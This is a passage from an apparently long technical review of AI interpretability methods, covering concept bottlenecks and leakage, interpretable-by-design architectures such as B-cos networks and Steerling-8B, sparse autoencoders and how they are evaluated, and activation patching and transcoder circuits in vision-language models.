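Leakage occurs when concept scores carry information beyond the concepts they are named after. It can arise when developers train g and f together, because training adjusts the concept scores to improve the answer as well as to match the concept labels. If London streets help identify buses, g might learn to score "red paint" at 0.93 in London and 0.90 elsewhere, and f might learn to use the difference. The same mechanism could give "red paint" a high score when the photograph is too dark to show any colour. The arithmetic from concepts to answer would still be exact, but the explanation would describe the photograph incorrectly.

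In the extreme case, the concepts mean nothing at all. Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, explain a problem that earlier research had found. Suppose an image encoder produces d activations, φ, and an ordinary classifier computes its answer as Wφ. A concept bottleneck on the same encoder computes

y = W_F W_C φ

where W_C turns activations into n concept scores and W_F turns those into an answer. If W_C is random and n is at least d, there is almost certainly a matrix V that undoes it, so that V W_C is the identity matrix. Setting W_F = WV then gives

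y = W V W_C φ = Wφ

The model makes exactly the same predictions as the opaque classifier, even though its intermediate concept scores are random numbers labelled "crested head" and "long tail". High accuracy is therefore no evidence that concept scores measure the concepts they are named after.

One remedy is to limit how many concepts may contribute to a decision, often to about five, which makes this reconstruction much harder. Another is to train f on the true concept labels instead of g's scores, so that it never learns to use hidden signals. But then f isn't trained on inputs that contain g's mistakes, which it will receive when people use the model.

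The concept labels can also cause leakage. When Shi and colleagues train on a classification dataset, an object detector labels the concepts visible in each image, but it looks only for concepts that a language model listed for that image's class. If the list for fire engines includes "red" and the list for buses does not, a red bus will get a 0 for "red". The model's score for "red" may then come to mean something like "red, and probably a fire engine".

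### Matching images and text through concepts

Most concept bottlenecks choose from a fixed set of answers. Shi and colleagues removed this restriction by adding a concept layer to each side of CLIP. One layer turns the image into concept scores a, and the other turns any text into scores b for the same concepts. After setting negative scores to zero, the model computes the match as

z = e^τ · Σ (aⱼbⱼ) / (|a| |b|)

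where the sum includes only the few concepts with the largest products and τ is a learned scaling factor. If "a photo of a red bus" matches a picture, the explanation is a short list of concepts that score highly on both sides. There is no fitted matrix W_F to compensate for meaningless concepts, and users can supply new captions without retraining.

With five concepts per decision, the model averaged 71.08% accuracy on four image classification tests, 2.48% more than the best earlier concept bottleneck. It was less accurate than CLIP, by an average of 3.94% when the researchers had adapted the model to the dataset and 9.84% when they had not. It also did worse than CLIP at finding the right image for a text, by 2.48%, and the right text for an image, by 9.22%.

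This is a direct test of an interpretable design on images with text, and the loss in performance was moderate. The loss was smaller on familiar datasets than on unfamiliar ones, as expected if a list of concepts suits a known task better than an open-ended one. However, the model only scores how well images and text match. It also keeps CLIP's two encoders, so it does not show how they compute the concept scores.

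### Five ways to constrain a network

Gao and colleagues sort models that are interpretable by design into five paradigms, one of which includes concept bottlenecks. The paradigms overlap, and each has its own drawbacks.

| Paradigm | What the designers constrain | Example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional transparency | Each operation has a clear mathematical meaning | B-cos networks | Less flexible and less efficient to train |
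| Concept alignment | Internal variables stand for concepts people know | Concept bottleneck models | Lost information, and often a need for labels |
| Representational decomposability | Different factors occupy separate parts of the activations | Backpack language models | Hard to enforce without supervision or loss of flexibility |
| Explicit modularisation | A router sends each input to a few specialised modules | Mixture-of-experts models | Complicated routing, and modules that go unused |
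| Latent sparsity induction | Training leaves few connections or units active | Weight-sparse transformers | Harder to train and possibly less capable |

The oldest functionally transparent models add up a separate curve for each input:

F(x) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

This works well when the inputs are age and number of arrests, since a person can look at each curve. It's useless for raw pixels, because a pixel is evidence of a bus only in combination with the pixels around it.

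B-cos networks are a more promising design for images. Böhle and colleagues introduced them in 2022, and they constrain the whole network instead of one layer. An ordinary unit multiplies its input x by a weight vector w. If w has length 1, the result is |x| cos(x, w), where the cosine measures how well the input matches the weights. A B-cos unit raises the size of that cosine to a power B and keeps its sign:

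B-cos(x; w) = |x| · |cos(x, w)|ᴮ · sign(cos(x, w))

With B = 2, a match of 0.9 counts as 0.81 and a match of 0.3 as 0.09. The better match has nine times the effect of the weaker one, compared with three times in an ordinary unit. For a unit to produce a strong output, training has to align its weights with patterns that matter for the task.

The formula can also be written as

B-cos(x; w) = |cos(x, w)|ᴮ⁻¹ · (w · x)

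which is an ordinary weighted sum multiplied by a factor that depends on the input. For any one image, a stack of such layers therefore reduces to a single matrix, and the score for "bus" is a sum with one contribution from each input value. This summary follows from the network's own calculation, so no outside method has to estimate it. But it applies to one image at a time. Repainting the bus changes the matrix too, so the contributions do not predict how the score will respond. Researchers have since converted pretrained language models to this form by fine-tuning them. According to Gao and colleagues, this makes explanations more faithful.

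Kolmogorov–Arnold networks depart further from standard designs by putting a learned curve on every connection. Researchers can sometimes simplify the trained network into a short formula. But as these networks or their inputs grow, training often becomes slow and unstable, and the networks often perform worse than standard ones.

Backpack language models give each word in the vocabulary several fixed vectors, one for each of its senses, and predict the next word from a weighted sum of these vectors. Researchers can edit a single sense vector and see the effect. The design may work less well for phrases that mean more than the sum of their words' senses.

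Mixture-of-experts models have many modules, and a router selects only a few for each token. Developers usually adopt this design for efficiency and train the router to spread the work evenly, so the modules need not correspond to anything a person would recognise. Some researchers have tried to make them correspond more closely, for example by assigning modules to families of languages or by using hundreds of thousands of very small ones. With so many modules, training can easily leave some idle.

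In 2025, OpenAI researchers trained weight-sparse transformers, which are language models with most of their weights held at zero. In an ordinary network, each neuron takes part in many unrelated computations. A sparse model has few connections and must use them selectively, so the resulting circuits are small enough to follow. These models run inefficiently on current hardware, lose some capability, and are hard to scale up. The researchers also trained sparse and dense models together, with linear maps between their activations. Features found in the sparse model could then help label those in the dense one, which makes the sparse model partly a tool for explaining another model.

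Gao and colleagues' categories are broad enough that a model can fit one without being understandable. For example, they count gated feed-forward layers as latent sparsity, but many ordinary language models have these layers, and many also have experts. They acknowledge that a sparse feature can still respond to several unrelated things, and that researchers have no accepted way to measure intrinsic interpretability. They also report that most of the designs have run only at small or moderate scale. Their survey covers language models and describes none that answers questions about images.

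### Steerling-8B

Steerling-8B is unusually large for a language model built to be understood. It has 8 billion parameters, and Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at the company Guide Labs trained it on 1.35 trillion tokens of text (*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, 2026). Steerling writes by filling in blocks of 64 blank positions, whereas Gemma predicts one token after another. A concept layer like Steerling's works in both kinds of model.

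The concept layer comes after the last transformer layer. There, the model splits the final vector h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

The first part, k, is a weighted sum of vectors for 33,732 named concepts. The second, u, is a weighted sum for 101,196 further concepts that training forms without labels, and ε is whatever remains. Since the score for a word is the product of h with that word's output vector w, it splits in the same way:

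score = k · w + u · w + ε · w

The first two terms are sums over individual concepts, so anyone with the weights can see exactly how much each concept added to the score.

The named concepts came from a language model that tagged 44 million short passages and software that grouped the tags. A smaller model then labelled the training text. Guide Labs checked a sample of the names by showing people the words most typical of each concept. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the automatic names 3.98 on average, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people and 2.72 for names of related but different concepts.

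The split would be exact even if the concepts were random, because any vector equals any other vector plus a remainder. The size of the remainder, ε, is therefore more important than the exactness of the split. Training discourages the model from relying on ε by sometimes deleting it. By Guide Labs' measure, concepts account for 88% of the score in the base model and 89% after training to follow instructions. But this measure counts named and unlabelled concepts together, and three-quarters of the concepts are unlabelled, so it does not measure how much of an answer a person could interpret.

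In a test on a smaller model, removing the remainder raised the concepts' share to 100% by definition but lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday reasoning, from about 36% to 31%.

Another small test gave a result similar to that of the random concepts. During early training, the designers often replace the model's predicted concepts with the true labels, partly to prevent leakage. When they phased this out completely, accuracy did not suffer, but the concepts lost some of their meaning. An automatic judge rated how well the concepts' names fitted the words they promoted, and the rating stalled at about 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.7 when the designers kept using true labels half of the time.

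Correcting a concept is also less straightforward than in the bus example. To strengthen a concept, a user adds its vector to the model's activations. After the main training run, this made the intended concept more evident in the text than a written instruction did (1.07 against 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 2), but the quality of the text was much lower (0.97 against 1.59). About a third of the less common concepts never became active, however much the researchers strengthened them. Further training with such interventions raised the scores to 1.25 for the concept and 1.06 for quality.

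### The cost in capability

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues describe Steerling-8B as competitive with similar models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The base model averaged 51.6% on seven standard tests, compared with 48.2 to 67.3% for six open models of about the same size. The version trained to follow instructions did worse relative to its peers, averaging 33.6% on six tests, while five similar models averaged 45.4% and ranged from 27.9 to 55.4%.

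These figures do not show how much the concept layer alone reduces performance, since the models also differ in data, computation and how they generate text. To measure this, Guide Labs trained many smaller models with and without the layer, and concluded that the reduction is small and does not grow with scale. This is encouraging, but the list of concepts is the same size in every model, so it makes up about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model and 4% in Steerling-8B. The smallest interpretable models are therefore at a disadvantage compared with larger ones, so scale may appear to help more than it does.

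Steerling-8B is far behind current leading models. Its instruction-following version scored 44.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, where guessing would give 25%. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, scored 68.4%, and today's best models are far more capable than that. Steerling-8B also cannot process images, and nobody appears to have published a generative VLM whose answers pass through a layer of named concepts.

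Rudin's claim about accuracy holds up for tables of meaningful variables, where she made it most strongly. On images and open-ended text, the designs that come closest to full interpretability still have drawbacks. Strict bottlenecks discard information, concept layers on CLIP lower its accuracy, and Steerling-8B relies on an unexplained remainder.

### How much of the model the constraint covers

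In a 2024 position paper, Andreas Madsen and colleagues objected that designers often constrain only part of a supposedly interpretable model. The same objection applies to Steerling-8B, which Madsen later worked on. The model's concept layer contains about 4% of its parameters. The 32 transformer layers before it are ordinary and opaque, and they determine which concepts become active.

The designers reply that they never claimed the whole model was understandable. They call a model inherently interpretable only for a particular kind of question, and they set five conditions. The variables in the explanation must be part of the computation, and the explanation must correctly predict what happens when someone changes them. The changes must be of a kind that occurred in training. The names must describe the variables accurately, and the variables must account for a stated share of the output.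 Leakage violates the naming condition even when the numerical predictions are perfect.

This is a reasonable standard, and more precise than most uses of "interpretable". It also fits Rudin's view that models range from fully transparent to lightly constrained. But how useful the guarantee is depends on the question. The concept layer could help show whether a model used a forbidden concept, such as a patient's race, provided that the information had not leaked into another concept or the remainder, but it would not show why a concept became active.

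B-cos networks and weight-sparse transformers address the objection more directly, because they are constrained throughout. The B-cos constraint gives an exact sum over the input but doesn't name any intermediate step, and weight sparsity gives short circuits whose parts researchers still have to identify. A VLM with a concept layer like Steerling's could show that "red vehicles" raised the score for "red". An investigator would still have to analyse the earlier layers, as in any other trained network, to find out whether that concept came from the paint on the bus or from the London street behind it.

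## Finding readable features inside a trained model

To find out whether "red" came from the paint or from the street, an investigator could start with the neurons, the smallest units in those earlier layers. Researchers have long searched for neurons with a clear meaning. According to Barez and colleagues, Zeiler and Fergus found in 2014 that the early layers of an image network detected edges, and others soon found neurons in text networks that tracked quotation marks and brackets. In 2021, Goh and colleagues at OpenAI described multimodal neurons in CLIP, including one that responded to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and pictures of Spider-Man.

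Most neurons are harder to name. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach et al., 2025) shows a CLIP neuron that responds to a wide range of objects, from mobile phones to rulers. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. If Gemma had a neuron that responded to both red paint and wet roads, an investigator who found it active could not tell from that alone which of the two the model had detected.

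### More features than dimensions

The superposition hypothesis, which Elhage and colleagues developed in 2022, holds that a network represents each feature as a direction, meaning a pattern across many neurons, and that it stores more features than it has dimensions. The directions then have to overlap, and each neuron takes part in several of them.

Suppose a model has only two numbers in which to record three features of a photograph. It can place their directions 120 degrees apart:

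red paint = (1, 0)

bus = (−½, √3/2)

wet road = (−½, −√3/2)

A later layer can read a feature by taking the dot product of the activations with the feature's direction and replacing negative results with zero. If the photograph shows only red paint, the activations are (1, 0) and the readings are 1 for red, 0 for bus and 0 for wet road, which is correct. If it shows a red bus, the activations are the sum of the two directions, (½, √3/2), and the readings for red and bus are both ½. If all three features are present, the directions cancel and every reading is zero. Neither activation corresponds to a single feature. The first, for example, rises with red paint and falls with buses and wet roads.

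Superposition therefore works well only if few features are present at once. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, express this as a product. For features i and j with directions dᵢ and dⱼ,

interference = (dᵢ · dⱼ) × πᵢⱼ × Mᵢⱼ

where πᵢⱼ is how often the two are active together and Mᵢⱼ is the average product of their strengths when they are. Red paint and buses overlap by −½ in the example. If they occur together in 2% of photographs, each at strength 1, the interference is −0.01, and if they never occur together it is zero. A real model also has much more room. In 2,560 dimensions, a very large number of directions can be nearly perpendicular to one another.

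If the hypothesis is right, researchers need a way to find the directions other than inspecting neurons one by one. They can compare the model's activations with vectors whose meaning they already know, or try to learn the directions from the activations.

### Reading image tokens as words

The logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, takes the first approach. It takes the output matrix W, which normally turns only the last vector into word scores, and applies it to a vector h from an earlier layer:

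scores = W h

The logit lens applies a model's output matrix to a token's vector at an intermediate layer, which gives each word in the vocabulary a score. For an image token over a red bus, the highest scores might go to "bus" and "red". The method tends to work best in late layers, where the vectors are already close to the form that the matrix expects. Because the matrix is meant for predicting the next word, the lens can also return a word that would follow the one shown in the image. When a picture contained the printed word "couch", for example, it could return "potato", as in "couch potato".

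Krojer and colleagues designed LatentLens to avoid these problems. They ran 2.99 million image captions through a language model as ordinary text and stored the vectors it computed for the words at eight layers. To interpret an image token, they find the stored vectors with the highest cosine similarity to it. For example, a patch of a church tower matched the word "clocks" in a caption about a large tower with clocks.

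GPT-5 rated each token's readability using the image, with a box around the token's region and the eight surrounding ones, and the five best-matching words. A token counted as readable if at least one word named something visible there, something conceptually related, or something elsewhere in the image. GPT-5's ratings agreed substantially with people's on 1,020 cases (Cohen's kappa of 0.68, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

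LatentLens made 68% of image tokens readable, averaged over 15 VLMs and all the layers tested. The logit lens made 24% readable, and comparing image tokens with the vectors the model assigns to words at its input made 32% readable. The researchers built nine of the models themselves by combining an encoder with a language model. For the six ready-made VLMs, the share of tokens LatentLens made readable ranged from 86% for Molmo-7B-D to 33–35% for two models with more than 30 billion parameters. In November 2026, Krojer and colleagues traced the drops in readability in three models to a few stored vectors that were the nearest match for most image tokens, whatever the picture showed. After they rescaled each dimension to remove this effect, readability in those models stayed at roughly 50–80% in every layer.

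The image tokens entering the language model most resembled word vectors from its middle layers, often layers 8 to 16. This may help explain why a small connector is enough to join an encoder to a language model, since the connector's output already resembles the model's representations of words in context.

The 68% figure is generous, though. A token covering the bus could count as readable because one of its five words named a tree across the street. LatentLens also takes all its words from descriptions of pictures, whereas the logit lens chooses from a vocabulary full of punctuation and word fragments. A readable token shows only that its vector resembles a vector for a suitable word, and Krojer and colleagues have not tested whether their readings affect the model's answers.

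Testing whether a model uses the information in its image tokens requires changing those tokens. Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026), in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, placed the question before the image so that it could influence the image tokens. They found that a simple classifier could predict from an object's tokens whether the question was about that object. They then calculated the average difference between an object's tokens when it was relevant to the question and when it was not, and added this vector to the tokens of other objects. In a picture with a single green shape, adding the vector to a blue cross made the model count two green shapes. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, such edits changed about 60% of correct counts and nearly all correct answers in two other tasks, while random vectors of the same length were consistently less effective. These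 results are much better evidence that the model uses the information than the classifier's accuracy alone.

### Learning a dictionary of features

Lenses can return only words that someone has supplied. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its own list of directions. Its encoder turns a vector of activations x into a list of feature activations z, and its decoder uses them to rebuild the vector:

z = σ(W_enc(x − b))

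x̂ = b + Σₖ zₖdₖ

Here σ sets negative values to zero, b is a learned offset and dₖ is the direction of feature k. Training minimises

|x − x̂|² + λ Σₖ zₖ

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, the second penalises feature activity, and λ sets the balance between them. Many newer versions drop the second term and keep only the K largest feature activations. In the two-dimensional example, the sparsest description of (½, √3/2) is red paint and bus, both at full strength. An autoencoder that found this description would undo the interference, although a simple encoder may not find the best description for every input.

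The features come without names, so a person or a language model usually labels each one by looking at the images that activate it most and guessing what they have in common. The guess can be wrong even if it fits all of those images. A feature that is active on twenty pictures of running dogs could represent dogs, one breed or running. A better procedure tests the label by using it to predict the feature's activation on new images, including some that almost fit the label.

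Steering tests whether a feature affects the output. The investigator sets zₖ to a chosen value α, decodes the result and lets the model continue from there. If raising a feature labelled "pencil" makes the model write about pencils, that is evidence for the label that does not depend on how similar the feature's top images look.

Pach and colleagues changed the values of individual features in LLaVA-1.5, a VLM that uses CLIP as its vision encoder. They gave it a blank white image and asked for a short love poem. As they increased one feature's value on all the image tokens, the poem mentioned more attributes of pencils, until it was entirely about pencils. When they set other features to negative values, the model left a knife or a laptop out of its descriptions of photographs that showed them, but still mentioned the other objects.

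In a larger test, the researchers set features to 100 one at a time and asked the model to describe the image in one word. They then used CLIP to score how well the word matched the images that most activated the feature. With the white image, the average similarity rose from 0.212 to 0.259. Random pairs of pictures and class names scored 0.185, and correct pairs scored 0.283. Steering therefore had a substantial effect, but many of the words must still have missed the feature's apparent meaning.

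A monosemanticity score measures whether each feature responds to one kind of thing. It is the average similarity between pairs of images, as measured by a separate image network, DINOv2, with more weight on pairs in which both images strongly activate the feature. The best original CLIP neuron in each layer scored 0.01, while the best SAE features scored between 0.57 and 1.00. Even when the SAE had no more features than the layer had neurons, about 90% of its features scored better than the original neurons. People who compared the top images of two neurons agreed with the score 79% of the time, and 93.5% of the time when the scores were furthest apart.

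The score rises with visual similarity, which is not quite the same as having one meaning. A feature for redness that responded to buses, tomatoes and lipstick would help explain the answer "red", but it could score lower than a feature for close-up pictures of koalas.

### Borrowing labels from text

Language models already have SAEs with labelled features, and training new ones for a large model is expensive. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, reuse the text features for images. Their method, VISTA, trains the connector between an image encoder and a language model with an additional loss, which is the error an existing text SAE makes when it reconstructs the image tokens:

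total loss = error in predicting the text + SAE reconstruction error

The connector therefore learns to produce image tokens that text features can describe. The researchers then look up the most active features in Neuronpedia, an online database of feature labels. With a DINOv2 encoder and the language model Gemma-2-2B, at least one of the top three labels fitted the image roughly three times as often.

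The features were tested by editing only the image tokens that covered an object in 100 photographs. A language model gave each edit 2 points if the object was removed or replaced and the description contained no invented details, 1 if it did contain them, and 0 if the edit failed. VISTA averaged 1.43 for removal and 1.46 for replacement, while the best methods using SAEs trained on images averaged 1.06 and 0.99. Without the additional loss, the same edits scored 0.22 and 0.06.

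Much of VISTA's advantage came from its encoder, DINOv2. The rival methods used CLIP, and VISTA with CLIP scored only 0.40 and 0.18, worse than either rival's standard version. Kravets and colleagues plausibly attribute this to where each encoder stores information about an object. With DINOv2, the token that most strongly activated an object's feature lay over that object in 93% of cases, compared with 20% for CLIP. Editing the tokens over a cat has little effect if the information about the cat is in other tokens.

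VISTA's results are also weaker evidence about ordinary VLMs than they might seem, because training with an additional loss created the agreement between image tokens and text features. Without that loss, image tokens fit the text features only in the last layers of Gemma and in no layer of LLaMA-3.1-8B. VISTA belongs to both traditions because it analyses a language model after training and also makes the connector easier to interpret by design.

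### Reconstruction errors and random seeds

An SAE's reconstruction error can be large. In one of Pach and colleagues' experiments, the SAE explained 31% of the activations' variance when only one feature could be active, 67% with 20 features and 75% with 50. Allowing fewer active features generally made the features more coherent, and so easier to read, but made the reconstruction less accurate.

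The error also complicates steering. Pach and colleagues passed the decoded vectors to the language model, so each edit also removed whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, describe a way to avoid this. If z becomes z′, the investigator can change the original activations by only the difference:

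x′ = x + Σₖ (z′ₖ − zₖ)dₖ

The reconstruction error then stays in the activations, so any effect comes from the edit. This resolves the objection for steering, but it does not show what the error contains, and a large edit may still produce activations that never occur naturally.

Another problem is that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features when their training starts from different random numbers. Paulo and Belrose found that many features in one SAE had no close counterpart in another. If a feature such as "red vehicles" appears in only one training run, it is hard to call it a feature of the model.

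Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether matching features at least have the same effect. He trained five SAEs on a layer of DINOv2 or SigLIP, paired each sampled feature with the feature in another SAE whose direction was most similar under a one-to-one matching, and removed the two separately. If δ is the change in the encoder's output from removing one feature and δ′ the change from removing its match, the error is

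ε = Σ |δ′ − δ|² / Σ |δ|²

summed over the test images. A pair passed if ε was at most 0.25. The share that passed was 12% in the middle of DINOv2, 41% near the end of SigLIP and 70% near the end of DINOv2 with a smaller dictionary. Between 8% and 58% of the sampled features passed with their matches in all four other SAEs.

For defenders of SAEs, this is encouraging evidence that some features recur and that investigators can identify them. No pair passed when the second SAE had random directions or when Li shuffled the matches. Those controls were weak tests, however, because two features can hardly pass unless their directions are already very similar. A large share of features, including most of those in the middle of DINOv2, still depend on the particular training run. Allowing several features in the second SAE to match one in the first helped only slightly, so the failures do not mainly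 come from one SAE splitting a feature that the other keeps whole.

### Scores that near-random features can match

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether the usual tests can distinguish a learned dictionary from a mostly random one. They first made artificial activations by combining 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. In the more realistic version of this test, four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, which keeps a fixed number of features for each input, recovered 43%. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features.

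They then trained SAEs on the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B while restricting what the SAEs could learn. In one version, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. It explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for a normal SAE. The best scores among the restricted versions were close to those of normal SAEs on automatic tests of feature labels (0.87 against 0.90), predicting a text's topic or sentiment from one feature (0.69 against 0.72), and targeted edits (0.73 against 0.72). A targeted edit might make the model place Paris in Japan while it still gives French as the city's language.

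These "random" SAEs could learn more than the name suggests. A cosine of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, and the encoder could still learn which inputs activated each feature. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the explained variance fell to 58% and the editing score to about 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues criticize how researchers evaluate SAEs but do not reject the method. They did not test VLMs or transcoders (sparse networks that imitate one component of a model). They reasonably propose that a new SAE should clearly outperform these baselines before anyone takes its scores as evidence of real features.

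For images, even the scores can be poor. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) tested three types of SAE on three image encoders and three collections of photographs. They divided each image into 16 squares and had LLaVA-1.5 caption every square. For each feature, they gave a Gemma model the captions and the feature's activations for five images. Gemma guessed what the feature represented and used the guess to predict its activations on ten other images. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

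The SAEs explained 89–99% of the variance, but their average label scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. Pach and colleagues' monosemanticity score was also low, at 0.11 or less, and it ranked the SAEs' interpretability differently than the label scores did.

The procedure probably explains part of the low score. LLaVA was asked only about textures, shapes and colours, so a feature for buses might get captions about red rectangles and fail the test. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that captions lose visual information and that errors can build up across steps. Some of their SAEs were also barely sparse, with about half of all features active on any patch in one type. The only type with fewer than 1% active scored between 0.28 and 0.43. People's scores in a small survey correlated with the automatic ones at 0.62 (95% interval 0.13 to 0.87), but the survey covered only two features and 14 images.

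### The model's structure or the tool's

Lamsiyah and colleagues reviewed 138 studies of SAEs, mainly in language models, and argue that researchers often use evidence for one claim to support another. They set out what would count as weak and strong evidence for each. Applied to a feature labelled "red", their standards look like this:

| Claim | Weak evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|
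| The feature responds to red things | Its top images are red | The label predicts its activation on new images, including orange and pink ones |
| It can predict the answer "red" | The two are correlated in the training data | It predicts well on new data, compared with a classifier given the same information |
| The model uses it to answer "red" | It is active when the model answers "red" | Edits have the predicted effect, with checks for reconstruction error and other routes to the answer |
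| It can control the answer | A few successful examples | It works better than simpler methods, with few side effects |

Successful steering can support the last claim without supporting the one about use. The survey describes an experiment by Makelov and colleagues in which an edit changed a model's answers through a normally dormant pathway, so it did not identify the pathway the model ordinarily used. Conversely, removing only one of two features that represent the same colour may change nothing, as with the two red buses.

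SAEs are also not always the best tool for controlling a model. In a test of making a language model answer in a chosen language, a simple direction calculated from average activations scored 84.5, while one based on SAE features scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap. The survey recommends a simpler method when the target is known in advance. SAEs are more useful when an investigator does not yet know what to look for.

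A readable feature may even reflect the data more than the model. The survey cites experiments in which SAEs scored similarly on some trained and untrained language models. An untrained network's activations still depend on its input, so red patches might activate a "red" feature there too.

An SAE's settings also affect which features it finds. In Li's experiments near the end of DINOv2, doubling the dictionary from 3,072 to 6,144 features reduced the share of matches with the same effect from 70% to 41%. A larger dictionary may split one feature into several, and researchers have no agreed way to decide which version is correct. Some properties may not divide naturally into features. Costa and Tolooshams mention evidence that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. If a VLM represented hues in the same way, an SAE could divide the circle into "red", "orange" and "yellow"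 at points that play no role in the model's computation.

The evidence suggests that SAEs find some of the model's own structure. Raising one feature reliably turns a love poem into a poem about pencils, which would be hard to explain if that feature had no connection to how LLaVA processes pictures. But the boundaries between features depend partly on the SAE used, and most published labels have not passed the stronger tests in the table. A "red" feature is more credible if it reappears with other seeds and dictionary sizes, and if changing it alters the model's answer for photographs where the paint is a different colour from the one the street scene suggests.

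## Tracing the steps from image to answer

A well-tested "red" feature is only one part of the computation. Explaining the answer about the bus also requires showing what activated the feature and how it raised the score for the word "red". A circuit is a set of connected components that together produce a behaviour. Researchers find circuits by intervening on activations or calculating how much each component contributes to later ones.

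### Copying activations from one run to another

Activation patching needs two inputs that differ in one respect, such as the photograph of the red bus and a copy in which the bus is blue. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) sets out the usual procedure:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the red bus and the software stores its activations.
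2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the blue bus.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the blue bus again, but the software replaces one activation with the stored one from the red bus.

For each run, the investigator calculates the logit difference (LD), which is the score for "red" minus the score for "blue". The effect of the patch is then

recovery = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

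If the three differences are 4, −4 and 2, the recovery is 6/8, so this one activation restored three-quarters of the model's preference for "red". Unlike a successful probe, this result shows that later layers respond to the activation.

The corrupted input determines what the test can show. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds enough random noise to the image tokens to reduce accuracy to chance, then restores one component at a time. If restoring a component improves accuracy, that component carries information about the image, but the information could be the bus's shape or position. Changing only the bus's colour in the corrupted image isolates the components that carry colour information.

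*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), a paper on models that control robots, points out that patching is also slow because each measurement takes another run of the model. Testing Gemma's residual stream at 262 positions in 34 layers would take 8,908 runs for one photograph, without testing any individual attention heads. Researchers therefore often use gradients to estimate the effects of all components at once, though the estimates are less exact.

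### Building a circuit in Gemma-3-4B

Patching can show that an activation matters without showing what it represents. Yang and colleagues tried to find out both by rewriting Gemma's computation in terms of features. They used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to turn the input of a feed-forward network into that network's output:

z = TopK(ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc))

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

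ReLU sets negative values to zero and TopK keeps only the largest ones, in this case 48. Yang and colleagues trained one transcoder for each of the 34 feed-forward networks, with about 164,000 features apiece, on a mixture of text, captioned photographs and questions about images. Putting the transcoders in place of the feed-forward networks gives a replacement model. It differs from Gemma at each layer by

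e(x) = FFN(x) − TC(x)

The next step is to choose one image and prompt and freeze the non-linear parts of the model. Attention weights, rescaling factors and the on-off state of each feature stay at the values they had for that input. What remains is addition and multiplication by fixed numbers, so the contribution of a feature s to a later feature t is

A(s→t) = aₛ · w(s→t)

w(s→t) = dₛᵀ J eₜ

Here aₛ is the activation of s, dₛ is the direction that s adds to the residual stream, and eₜ is the direction t responds to. The matrix J describes how the frozen attention and rescaling carry a vector from s to t. The input to t is the sum of all contributions that reach it.

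Suppose a late feature for "red vehicle" receives 2.0 from a "red paint" feature (activation 4, weight 0.5) and 0.6 from a "London street" feature (activation 2, weight 0.3). Another 0.4 comes from an error node, which represents the part of an earlier layer's output that the transcoder failed to reproduce. The "red paint" feature supplies two-thirds of the total of 3.0. If the error node had supplied 2.0 instead, the graph would mostly show that the features had missed something. Error nodes record how much the features leave unexplained, but nobody can interpret what the nodes contain.

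The full graph is far too large to read, so the software keeps only enough nodes to cover 80% of the influence on the output and enough links to cover 98%. This usually leaves fewer than 2,000 features. Researchers then examine the images and texts that most activate each feature. For image tokens, they also use attention rollout from the vision encoder to guess which part of the picture a token represents. A general collection of images was sometimes not enough, so for a picture of a sea otter, the researchers added 30 more sea otter images. Finally, they group features that seem to have the same function and add up the links between groups to produce a diagram called the circuit.

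The sums are exact only while everything else stays frozen. The graph can show that a head carried information about redness from the bus to the last position, but not why the head attended to the bus rather than the awning. *DifFRACT* (2026), which adapts the method to an image generator, adds that the link between two features is the same for every input if it passes only through feed-forward networks. If the link also passes through attention, it holds only for a single prompt.

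### Mars, Earth and a sixth finger

In the circuits Yang and colleagues drew, features that combined visual appearance with meaning emerged only from about layer 20. Most earlier features were either visual or textual, though some in the lower layers responded to numerals. The sea otter activated a feature for sea lions, which look similar, and another for animals with "sea" in their names, such as sea urchins and sea slugs. A picture of Mars activated features for space shuttles, although it contained no spacecraft.

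To test the Mars circuit, the researchers gave the model a picture of Mars with the words "This is the planet", suppressed the visual features for Mars in the middle layers, and switched on the Earth features they had found in a separate circuit. Later features and the final output changed to ones related to Earth. This is good evidence that those features can direct the answer.

When shown a hand with six fingers, Gemma incorrectly completed "The number of fingers in the image is" with "5". It scored "6" no higher than unrelated digits such as "1" or "7". The graph contained a direct route from the image tokens to the output "5" through features associated with five, including one that combined the appearance of a hand with the number. The model seems to have recognised a hand and supplied the usual number of fingers. A heatmap over the fingers would have looked much the same if the model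 had been counting them.

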